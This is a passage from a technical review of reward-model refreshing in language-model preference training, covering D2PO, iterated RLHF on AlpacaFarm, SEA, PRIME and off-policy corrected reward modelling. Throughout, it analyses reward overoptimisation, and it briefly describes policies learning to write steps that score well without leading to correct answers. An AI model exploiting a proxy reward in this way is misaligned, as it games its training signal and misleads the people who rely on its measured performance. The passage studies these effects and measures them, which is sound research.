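Slower adaptation made little difference in full training runs. When Singhal and colleagues replaced D2PO's reward model with a separate DPO discriminator that learned from the same gold labels, the policies were about as good overall. Over a whole run, the discriminator receives thousands of labels rather than fifty, which may be enough for it to catch up.

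Using the policy itself as the discriminator was much less reliable. In this variant, the policy's implicit reward supplies the silver labels, while new gold labels keep arriving as usual:

| Task | Result with the policy as its own labeller |
|---|---|
| Word Collector | Poor |
| Unique Nouns | Failed to converge |
| Math Expressions | Failed to converge, with high instability and low rewards |
| Contrastive Distillation | Best of the three discriminators |

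Singhal and colleagues suspect that wrong silver labels caused the failures by changing the labeller. If so, one fresh gold label for every 16 silver labels, the ratio on Word Collector, Unique Nouns and Math Expressions, was not enough to prevent this.

The success on Contrastive Distillation may be due to the form of its gold reward, which is a difference of log-probabilities, like the implicit reward. A policy could represent such a reward more naturally than a count of nouns. Even so, training on this task failed when gold labels made up a smaller share of the data.

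Chen and colleagues later had more success with implicit rewards in DICE, which replays old gold labels but collects no new ones. DICE uses larger chat models and keeps the labeller fixed within each round, whereas D2PO's self-labelling policy changes after every update. The two results are compatible, since a policy may be able to label its own answers for a while if it labels accurately at the start and each round keeps it close to its original gold data.

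### Chat prompts and AlpacaEval

The two chat settings use Llama-2-7B and UltraFeedback prompts. In one, the gold source is GPT-4, which scores answers from 1 to 5. In the other, it is EurusRM, which at the time led RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. A run of 200 steps with Llama-2-7B took about 18 hours, while 2,000 steps with OPT-125m took 2.5 hours.

D2PO reached a higher gold reward than the alternatives within the label budget in both settings. Singhal and colleagues call this initial evidence, and their caution is justified. With GPT-4 as the gold source, the budget was 500 labels, and they plotted a moving average of 50 scores collected during training rather than scores on a fixed set of test prompts. With EurusRM as the gold source, they used a fixed set of 200 prompts, but the budget is 3,000 labels in the text and 500 in the figure caption.

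They then tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.34% |
| OPO with a static reward model | 8.10% |
| OPO with GPT-4 labels | 6.37% |
| D2PO with GPT-4 labels | 8.26% |
| OPO with EurusRM labels | 10.43% |
| D2PO with EurusRM labels | 6.34% |

Two of the five trained policies scored below the starting model, although Singhal and colleagues write that performance at least does not degrade. One of the two, D2PO with EurusRM labels, scored lowest in the table, even though D2PO had done best by EurusRM's own scores. OPO with gold labels, also from EurusRM, had the highest win rate. These results show no sign of an advantage from refreshing the reward model, and D2PO with GPT-4 labels was almost level with the static reward model.

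Most of these differences are too small to interpret. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 7% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, and only the 10.43% is clearly different from the others. Singhal and colleagues also used different rules to choose checkpoints, taking the one with the highest gold reward for OPO and the one that the refreshed reward model scored highest for D2PO. They found that the refreshed model's scores tracked the gold reward well enough to decide when to stop training, which would save gold labels in practice.

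They attribute the lack of a pattern to disagreement between their gold sources and AlpacaEval's judge. If that is right, the benchmark is weak evidence for or against an effect of staleness, because a reward model can agree perfectly with EurusRM on the newest answers and still train a policy that another judge rates lower.

### Which comparisons come closest to isolating staleness

OPO (static RM) and OPO (gold) differ in several ways besides staleness. Their gold labels cover different answers, they make different numbers of policy updates, and in the 50,000-label experiment they have different gold budgets. OPO (static RM) also trains the policy on labels from a reward model, which makes mistakes even on answers like those it was trained on, while OPO (gold) uses gold labels directly. A difference in final reward therefore reflects all of these factors as well as staleness.

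OPO (gold) led on Word Collector despite having fewer gold labels and training on far fewer distinct pairs, which makes its lead more convincing. But the initial mismatch with UltraFeedback and the reward model's ordinary errors both worked in its favour, and the experiment gives no way to subtract their effects from the lead.

Other comparisons hold more constant:

| Comparison | Gold labels | What stays the same | What differs besides the age of the labels |
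|---|---|---|---|
| OPO (static RM) and D2PO on Word Collector | 5,600 each | Silver labels, loss | Initial mismatch with UltraFeedback; 4,000 gold labels also update D2PO's policy |
| OPO (static RM) and D2PO on Contrastive Distillation | 3,600 each | Silver labels, loss | 2,000 gold labels also update D2PO's policy |
| Starting and refreshed reward model on D2PO's pairs | More for the refreshed model | The pairs they judge | Number of gold labels |
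| Reward model before and after five new labels | Five more after | The pairs it judges | Almost nothing, but only early in training |

Contrastive Distillation offers the best evidence about the effect on the policy. The static reward model was trained on OPT-125m's own answers, so it did not start with the mismatch that affects Word Collector. Both methods used the same number of gold labels and the same number of silver labels, and until the end of the run D2PO's reward model had been trained on fewer gold labels than the static one. D2PO still reached a higher reward. Only about 3% of the labels its policy trained on were gold, though these were more accurate than the rest and may have had a disproportionate effect.

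The test with five new labels is the cleanest one for the reward model itself, because the amount of data barely changes. But it covers only the beginning of training, and its clearest result may reflect the reversal of a single bad rule. The comparison between the starting and refreshed reward models covers the whole run but confounds newer labels with more labels. A third reward model, trained on as many gold labels as the refreshed one but all from the initial policy, would remove that confound.

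Two further runs would help to separate the effects on the policy. One would use gold labels for all 64,000 pairs, to show what the policy could achieve with perfect labels and the same number of updates. The other would randomly flip a share of those labels equal to the frozen reward model's error rate at the start of training. The difference in policy performance between these runs would estimate how much random labelling errors reduce it. If the policy performed even worse with the real frozen model, the cause would be the model's growing error rate or a pattern in its errors that the policy can exploit.

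### Later evidence

*WildReward* (2026) is relevant to one part of these results, although it does not compare static and gold labels. It trains reward models on records of people's conversations with chatbots and uses them to label answers for both offline and online DPO. In the offline version, the policy generated four answers to each prompt before training, while in the online version the current policy generated eight during training. Both versions used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preference pair.

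Online DPO improved the policy, while offline DPO brought almost no improvement. This agrees with the 50,000-label experiment, where OPO (static RM) outperformed DPO. The comparison here is cleaner in one respect, because reward models supplied the labels in both versions and the offline answers came from the policy itself, but the number of answers per prompt still differed. The paper attributes the offline result to a mismatch between static data and the changing policy. It names reward models that evolve with new human interactions as a promising direction but did not test one.

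## Experiments with simulated annotators: how often to refresh

Each refresh of a reward model requires sending new answers to annotators and waiting for labels, so developers want to know how few refreshes they need. Researchers have tried schedules ranging from no refreshes to one after every 64 labels. Most of them use a large model in place of human annotators, both to supply the gold labels and to grade the finished policy.

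### No refresh

Gao and colleagues kept their reward models frozen, and later studies use their curves as a point of reference. They trained policies of 1.2 billion parameters with PPO and tracked the gold reward as each policy moved away from its starting point. Their measure of distance, $d$, is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. With the gold reward set to zero at the start, it followed

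$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the gains diminish. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss.

They found a slightly different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy stays the same and the reward model picks the best of $n$ answers. They chose it using experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

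The PPO curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$. The gold reward falls back to zero at $e d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is 55 and returns to zero when it is 403.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons brought no gain.

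In these runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the policy's movement sooner but didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance, which refreshing the reward model could do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the formula to DPO and related methods, which do not train a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold reward. Training with a pairwise loss therefore does not alone prevent overoptimisation.

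Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of refreshing. Suppose a developer divides training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, and every round covers a distance of $d/k$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$k\,R(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Using $k$ rounds instead of one adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. In the made-up example, four rounds would reach a gold reward of 5.6 at the distance where a frozen reward model had lost the whole gain in gold reward. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, while the fourth adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

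They did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for every $k$, since it implies that ever shorter rounds would raise the gold reward without limit. It is also little help in deciding how to allocate a fixed budget of gold labels, because both coefficients depend on the amount of data. Keeping them constant would probably require as many labels for each new reward model as for the first.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much a developer gains by buying more labels without refreshing. Their gold source was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers from a fixed policy. They found that the gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

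$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If $K$ is large enough not to be the limit, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 11%.

Their theory assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers' rewards. This is true when the initial policy writes all the answers, but not with refreshing, where earlier labels shape the policy that writes the next ones. The formula therefore describes the slow improvement from labelling a fixed policy's answers, and refreshing may bring faster improvement.

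### Three refreshes on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refreshing with instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for methods that learn from feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each of the four rounds had these steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
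2. A new reward model trains on the labels, always from the same starting checkpoint.
3. The policy trains against the reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The first round is ordinary training with a frozen reward model, so a full run contains three refreshes. Wolf and colleagues ran most configurations with eight random seeds. They varied how much each round kept from earlier ones:

| What the new round inherits | Options | Result |
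|---|---|---|
| Labels | Newest 1,000; 1,000 sampled from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward models | Newest only; average or lowest score of all; average of their weights | Little difference between newest, average score and average weights with small reward models |
| Policy | Restart from the fine-tuned model; continue from the last policy; start in between | Restarting was the most reliable |

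In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. In the fourth round, with the policy restarted each round, the score stayed positive in that range with every method of combining the labels. Pooling led most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

The runs that used only the newest labels are the most informative about staleness. Their fourth reward model was trained on 1,000 labels, as many as the first, but the answers came from a later policy, and it still prevented the collapse. A larger training set therefore doesn't explain the result, although labels from earlier rounds had also shaped the later policy.

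Pooling's lead is harder to explain. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels. A reward model trained on 1,000 labels sampled at random from the same four rounds did only slightly better than one trained on the newest 1,000, so most of pooling's advantage seems to come from having more labels. The number of labels may also have mattered more than usual here, because 1,000 is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to become useful.

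The experiment does not include a policy trained with a single reward model that was itself trained on 4,000 gold labels of the initial policy's answers. That run would show whether collecting the same number of gold labels over four rounds works better than collecting them all in one.

#### Restarting the policy

The policy's starting point made a large difference. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. With the same method of sampling labels, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model improved in every round.

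Continuing from the last policy is closest to what Gao and colleagues assumed, but its failure does not refute their prediction. By their formula, $k$ rounds give $k$ times the result of one round. If one round runs so long that the policy ends up worse than it started, more rounds of the same length add to the loss. The formula therefore favours short rounds, and 6,000 steps may have been too many between refreshes.

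Restarting means that each policy has to relearn what the previous one had learned. The compromise was to start from weights between the previous round's starting and final weights. Policies that started there improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The compromise worked better with the larger reward models, and so did taking the average or lowest score across all the reward models. With the larger models, using the average or lowest score performed almost as well as pooling the labels.

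#### Diminishing gains

For most configurations, gains became small after the third round. The logarithm in Gao and colleagues' prediction would produce diminishing returns, but so would a reward model already close to the gold model. Wolf and colleagues saw the gap between the two models' scores narrow, which is consistent with the second explanation.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. To look beyond average scores, the researchers rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and compared their distributions. Even in later rounds, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point.

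This measure can miss differences between reward models, because two models can produce the same spread of scores while giving the high scores to different answers. The labels in OPO depend on which answer in each pair scores higher, so measuring how often the models agree on pairs would have tested staleness more directly.

### Using a refreshed reward model on a new policy

A developer who has refreshed a reward model several times may want to reuse the final version to train another policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that this can fail. They used simulated control tasks instead of language models. In each experiment, they trained a policy and a reward model together, with labels from a known reward function. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random weights.

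In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated animal learns to run. McKinney and colleagues varied the total policy training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training between rounds of labelling improved the original policy but made the new one worse. Their explanation is that a well-trained policy mostly produces good behaviour, so the labels contain little information about the difference between bad and mediocre behaviour, which a new policy needs to learn first.

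In a simpler task, the policy had to stay in one of two rooms. It rarely visited the other room, so the reward model's scores there were arbitrary and sometimes higher than any in the correct room. The new policies did much worse than the original almost as often as they did much better. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

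A refreshed reward model can therefore lose, or never gain, accuracy on the answers of a less advanced policy. The linear model retrained on lengths 4 to 7 in the theory section has this weakness. It would label the current policy's answers well but would be a bad labeller if policy training started again.

The same problem could affect the AlpacaFarm runs, where most policies restarted in every round and had to go through the early answers again. Pooled labels cover both early and later answers, which may be another reason pooling did well. However, a language model that starts from supervised fine-tuning is far more capable at the outset than a policy with random weights, so the problem may be less severe here than in the control tasks.

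*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a later test in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The researchers corrected flawed reward functions with feedback, then used them to train new policies. These policies came close to the best possible performance in all three simulations, but the glucose policy got worse when its training continued for much longer than the training that had produced the corrections. Refreshing had made the reward function reliable only up to about the point the earlier policies had reached.

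### A refresh after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules in one setting. The policy was Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The simulated annotator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled its choice from that probability, so it sometimes picked the answer with the lower score, as people do.

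There were 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, in batches of 64. The four methods were:

| Method | Whose answers get labels | Which two answers | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial policy's | Random | Trained once |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, with a new policy every 400 batches | Random | Retrained from its initial weights on all choices so far |
| Online | The current policy's | Random two of 16 | Updated after every batch |
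| Information-directed | The current policy's | The two of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain | Updated after every batch |

A period of 400 batches is 25,600 choices, so the periodic method completes seven periods within the 200,000 prompts. After each period, it also retrains the policy from its initial weights. Shorter periods would improve the results, but retraining from the start each time would soon take too much computation. The online method avoids this by adjusting both existing models slightly after each batch, about 3,100 times over all the prompts.

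#### The update rule

The policy doesn't train with DPO. For a prompt $x$ and an ordered pair of answers $y$ and $y'$, the main part of the online update is

$$\Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\phi$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the annotator prefers $y$. If the estimate is 80% and $\epsilon$ is zero, the policy raises the probability of $y$ with a strength of 0.3. The code then processes the pair in reverse order and lowers the probability of $y'$ with the same strength. When the reward model sees no difference between the answers, neither changes. In the DPO loss, by contrast, a silver label counts fully however unsure the reward model was.

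A second term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights. This limits how fast the policy changes but, unlike a penalty tied to a fixed reference policy, doesn't hold it near its starting point.

In each step of the online method, the annotator labels one pair for each of 64 prompts, and the reward model learns from these choices. The policy then trains on the same pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers to each prompt. It also trains on two pairs for each of 64 new prompts, which get no gold labels. In total, the policy trains on about four pairs for every gold label. Even on the labelled pairs, its update uses the reward model's estimate instead of the annotator's choice, so the gold labels affect the policy only through the reward model.

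Asghari and colleagues call the small constant $\epsilon$ the affirmative nudge. With an illustrative value of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the strengths in the example become 0.35 for $y$ and −0.25 for $y'$. The nudge makes every answer in the training pairs slightly more probable than it would otherwise become.

Without the nudge, the win rate of online training eventually collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. The researchers show that the nudge helps but don't establish why. In a textbook policy gradient, adding the same constant to every signal would not change the average update, so the effect probably depends on how the method selects its pairs or on its step size.

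The collapse shows that frequent refreshing is not enough to keep training stable. The reward model was never more than one batch behind the policy, so ordinary staleness is an unlikely cause. Possible causes include alignment collapse (the feedback effect from the theory section) and unstable optimisation.

#### Results

Information-directed training reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 choices as offline training did with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the simulator prefers the trained policy's answer to the initial policy's. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training.

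Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the gold choices, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online method. This agrees with most of the D2PO experiments, in which a refreshed reward model also did better than gold labels alone.

### Separating refreshing from exploration

The tenfold reduction in labels comes from several changes combined. Unlike offline training, information-directed training refreshes the reward model, chooses which pairs to label, trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and adds the nudge.

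Comparing periodic with offline training is the best way to isolate the effect of refreshing. Both methods use the same update rule, choose answers at random and start both models from the same weights. At 51,200 choices, for example, they have equal gold budgets, but half of the periodic method's labels are on answers from a policy that has already been through one period of training. With this kind of control, which the AlpacaFarm experiment lacked, the higher win rate of periodic training is good evidence that newer answers make labels more valuable.

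This comparison provides no evidence about the figure of 20,000, because the periodic method first refreshes at 25,600 choices and is the same as offline training until then.

Besides refreshing more often than periodic training, online training adds the nudge and the selection of extreme answers, and it lets the policy continue instead of restarting. The experiment has no version of the offline method with these additions, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from refreshing after every batch.

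Comparing online with information-directed training isolates the effect of exploration fairly well. To measure uncertainty, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each giving its own estimate for a pair of answers. The method sends the annotator the pair on which these estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, it chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

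D2PO instead picks pairs with nearly equal scores. Two answers can have equal scores because they are equally good, and then a gold label is close to random and provides little information. Disagreement within an ensemble is a better sign that more labels would improve the reward model. But it fails if all the networks overrate the same kind of answer, which is more likely when they share most of their weights, as they do here.

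### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project by extrapolation that their method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. They carried out neither run, and 1 billion is 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiment.

They fitted a curve to the win rates $w$ of each method as a function of the number of choices $n$:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

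The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. For the saving to grow from ten times at 20,000 choices to a thousand times at 1 million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed training as for offline training. The projection assumes this ratio stays the same far beyond the data. It also assumes both win rates keep rising towards 100%, and that neither policy size nor noise in the choices limits them.

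A ratio of label counts can also make a modest difference in quality look enormous. If offline training follows the square-root law of Aouad and colleagues, going from 200,000 labels to 1 billion would raise its gain in gold reward by only about 30%. On a curve that flat, a slightly better method needs far fewer labels to reach the same gold reward. The measured tenfold saving is subject to the same effect, though it lies within the range of the data for both methods.

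The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly. Asghari and colleagues write that they do not aim to give enough detail to reproduce it, and they developed each of the four methods by trial and error.

### SEA: a mixture of gold and silver pairs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, had earlier combined constant refreshing with exploration in a method called SEA. It is closer to OPO because the policy trains with a pairwise loss. The reward model is an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and it keeps learning from new gold labels. For each prompt:

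1. The current policy writes several candidate answers.
2. One randomly chosen member of the ensemble scores them, and its favourite becomes the first answer.
3. The second answer is the candidate for which the ensemble is least certain how it compares with the first.
4. The gold source labels the pair, and the ensemble trains on all the gold labels so far.
5. The policy trains on a mixture of gold pairs and silver pairs, with a randomly chosen member of the ensemble labelling each silver pair.

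Choosing a random member in step 2 is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using those that already look good. An answer can therefore be tested even if only some members score it highly.

SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many gold labels as ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rates in summarising Reddit posts. The policies had 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Online DPO also collected its answers and labels online, so avoiding stale labels cannot explain the difference.

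Liu and colleagues also added the parts of SEA one at a time with the smallest policy. Using the ensemble only to choose pairs for gold labelling improved on online DPO. Training the policy on silver pairs as well improved results further. Labels from a refreshed reward model can therefore be useful even to a policy that already gets a gold label for every prompt.

In another variant, the reward model kept learning while the policy stayed fixed, and the output was the answer the reward model scored highest. This variant stopped improving once the reward model had converged. Refreshing a reward model is of limited use unless the policy is also updated using it.

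SEA supports using refreshed silver labels, but it doesn't measure how much worse stale ones would have been, because none of the variants had a frozen reward model.

The best way to choose pairs depended on who would see the answers. With paid annotators, a poor answer does no harm as long as the label is informative. The rule in step 3 gave the best final policy in this case. For a product whose users supply the labels, Liu and colleagues recommend choosing two answers that look good. This gave users better answers during training, but the policy learned more slowly.

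### PRIME: gold labels from an automatic check

Gold labels cost almost nothing for some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, so only computation limits how often the reward model can be refreshed. Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards (PRIME; Cui et al., 2025) uses such labels to keep a process reward model up to date. This model scores the individual steps of an answer, although the labels cover only the final result.

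The method gets scores for steps without labels for steps. As *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) explains, it is enough to define the reward of a whole answer as a log-ratio between two language models, as in DPO:

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over the answer's tokens $y_t$, so each token has its own reward. Training $\pi_\phi$ to predict whether complete answers are correct therefore also trains the step rewards.

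According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME updates this model on the same batch of answers it uses for the policy. The policy's training signal combines the step rewards with the result of the check. Gold labels therefore affect the policy both directly and through the reward model, as in D2PO, but in PRIME every answer has a gold label.

A frozen process reward model could go stale in this setting even though the check never does, because the policy might learn to write steps that score well without leading to correct answers. The direct signal from the check would discourage such steps, and updating the reward model on those failures should lower their scores.

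PRIME avoids the main difficulty of refreshing only where an automatic check exists. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes it as applicable only to tasks with a binary outcome. PRIME does not directly solve the problem for creative writing or general chat, where gold labels come from someone's judgement.

### When the same simulator trains and grades

In the language model experiments with a simulated annotator, the same gold model usually supplied the labels and scored the resulting policy. This is a fair test of how well a method learns the gold model's preferences, but it cannot show whether people would prefer the policy.

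More frequent refreshing could even widen the difference. The gold model is itself a frozen reward model, trained on human judgements of other answers. It might, for example, overrate confident but wrong explanations. A proxy trained once on the initial policy's answers may never learn this error, because that policy rarely writes such explanations. If a later policy starts to write them, each refresh trains the proxy on the gold model's mistaken labels. The policy then writes more of them, and its measured gold reward goes up.

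Human annotators might notice the problem and mark such answers down. In that case, refreshing would correct the policy, but the simulation would show it making these answers worse.

Using a second judge for the final evaluation would expose some of these errors. When Singhal and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval 2, they no longer saw an advantage for D2PO over other methods. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-4o mini as the annotator, which made the learning curves noisier. The repeat tests whether SEA can learn from another annotator, but not whether a policy trained on one annotator's labels scores well under a different one.

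A simulator also answers immediately. At 64 choices per batch, 20,000 choices take about 313 rounds of labelling. If human annotators needed a day for each batch, pausing training until the labels arrived would add most of a year. If training continued in the meantime, the reward model would be out of date again by the time they arrived. The periodic schedule would need only one round of labelling for 25,600 choices. A team with slow annotators may therefore do best with a much less frequent schedule than the one that uses the fewest labels in simulation.

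## Updating the reward model without new gold labels

Refreshing a reward model usually means training it on data from a later policy, with new gold labels. Several methods adapt the reward model to the later policy without new gold labels, by reweighting the old ones or adding unlabelled answers. If these methods produce a better policy than a frozen reward model does, new gold information can't be the reason. The gain then indicates how much of the loss came from the policy's movement, though it is probably an underestimate because no such method corrects the reward model completely. This reasoning requires the rest of the training to stay the same, but in practice other parts of it usually change too.

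### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues keep the gold-labelled pairs from the initial policy $\pi_0$ and change how much each pair counts. Their method is called off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). For the policy at step $t$, a pair's importance weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

The annotator's preference cancels out of the formula because it depends only on the two answers, not on which policy generated them. Multiplying each pair's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by $w$ gives, on average, the loss on the current policy's own pairs.

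Take the length example from the theory section again, with a gold reward of $10y - y^2$ and a linear reward model. Suppose the initial policy writes answers of length 2, 4 and 7 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a later policy writes them with probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%. Per 1,000 pairs from the initial policy:

| Lengths in the pair | Gold winner | Number of pairs | Weight | Weighted number |
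|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 360 | 0.25 | 90 |
| 2 and 7 | 7 | 120 | 0.75 | 90 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 60 | 6.75 | 405 |

The other 460 pairs have answers of equal length. Without weights, the longer answer wins 480 of the 540 useful pairs, so the reward model learns to prefer longer answers and labels only 31% of the later policy's untied pairs correctly. Weighting makes the pairs of lengths 4 and 7 dominate, which turns the slope negative and raises agreement with gold to 69% with the same gold labels.

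The drawback is that 60 labels now carry more than two-thirds of the weight. The 540 weighted pairs are equivalent to about 121 equally weighted ones, based on a standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$.

For language models, the problem is far worse, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If every token in two 50-token answers becomes 10% more probable, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and if every token becomes 10% less probable, the weight is about 0.00003. Once the policy has moved a long way, a few pairs can determine the whole reward model. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for the weighted reward model is the ordinary bound multiplied by the largest weight. The ordinary bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes about a hundred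 times as many labels.

Weighting also cannot make up for missing data. A language model assigns every possible text a nonzero probability, which satisfies the method's formal condition, but a finite data set may contain nothing like the current answers. The theory section's data cover only lengths 1 to 3, and no weighting of them can reverse the linear model's preference for length.

To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weights of 6.75 and 0.25 in the table become 2.6 and 0.5. The flattened weights only partly correct for the policy's movement. Ackermann and colleagues also replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% initial and 10% current policy, so no weight can exceed 10.

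### Training in stages

In theory, the reward model needs new weights after every policy update. This would take too much computation, so the method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the gold labels with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO on 100,000 answers.
3. Compute the weights for the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. Reset the optimiser and PPO's value network, which predicts the reward a policy will get.
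5. Return to step 2.

Shorter stages gave worse final policies. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is the value network, which is inaccurate just after each reset. DPO has no value network, so online DPO might tolerate more frequent retraining of the reward model. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, each retraining took 52 minutes and each stage of PPO took 169 minutes.

They compared OCRM with PPO and DPO, and with two other methods that use no new gold labels. One is weighted preference optimisation, from *WPO* (2024), which reweights the offline DPO loss. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, proposed the other, RLP-SPG, which adds synthetic pairs to the reward model's training data. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs from the initial policy, and it also judged the final policies against reference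 answers. The tasks were TL;DR, which consists of summarising Reddit posts, and a shortened version of AlpacaFarm. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Task and policy | PPO | DPO | WPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | 64.5 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
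| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 70.3 | 71.5 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter runs used GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of PPO. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages of OCRM. Every other row comes from a single seed, and the AlpacaFarm gains are small enough that chance could explain them. On TL;DR, OCRM's advantage over PPO is large for every policy. OCRM also beat PPO when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both annotator and judge, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three stages of OCRM.

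### How much the weights contribute

OCRM changes more than the reward model. In a separate single-seed test on TL;DR, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model but moved the KL reference to the current policy, as in step 4:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
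| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

The new reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two stages of OCRM gained, and for about two-thirds of the gain from three stages. The remainders, 1.1 points for two stages and 4.2 for three, are similar to the variation between seeds. The frozen reward model was evidently still useful, since the policy kept improving when trained against it once the penalty allowed the policy to move further.

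The language-model experiments also flattened the weights with an exponent of $\eta = 0.001$. With this exponent and the cap of 10, no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. Weights can fall further below 1, but a weight falls to one half only when the probability ratio is about $2^{-1000}$. For two answers of 106 tokens each, the limit in the AlpacaFarm runs, every token would have to become about 26 times less probable. Most pairs therefore probably counted almost equally, which is far from the correction the theory describes.

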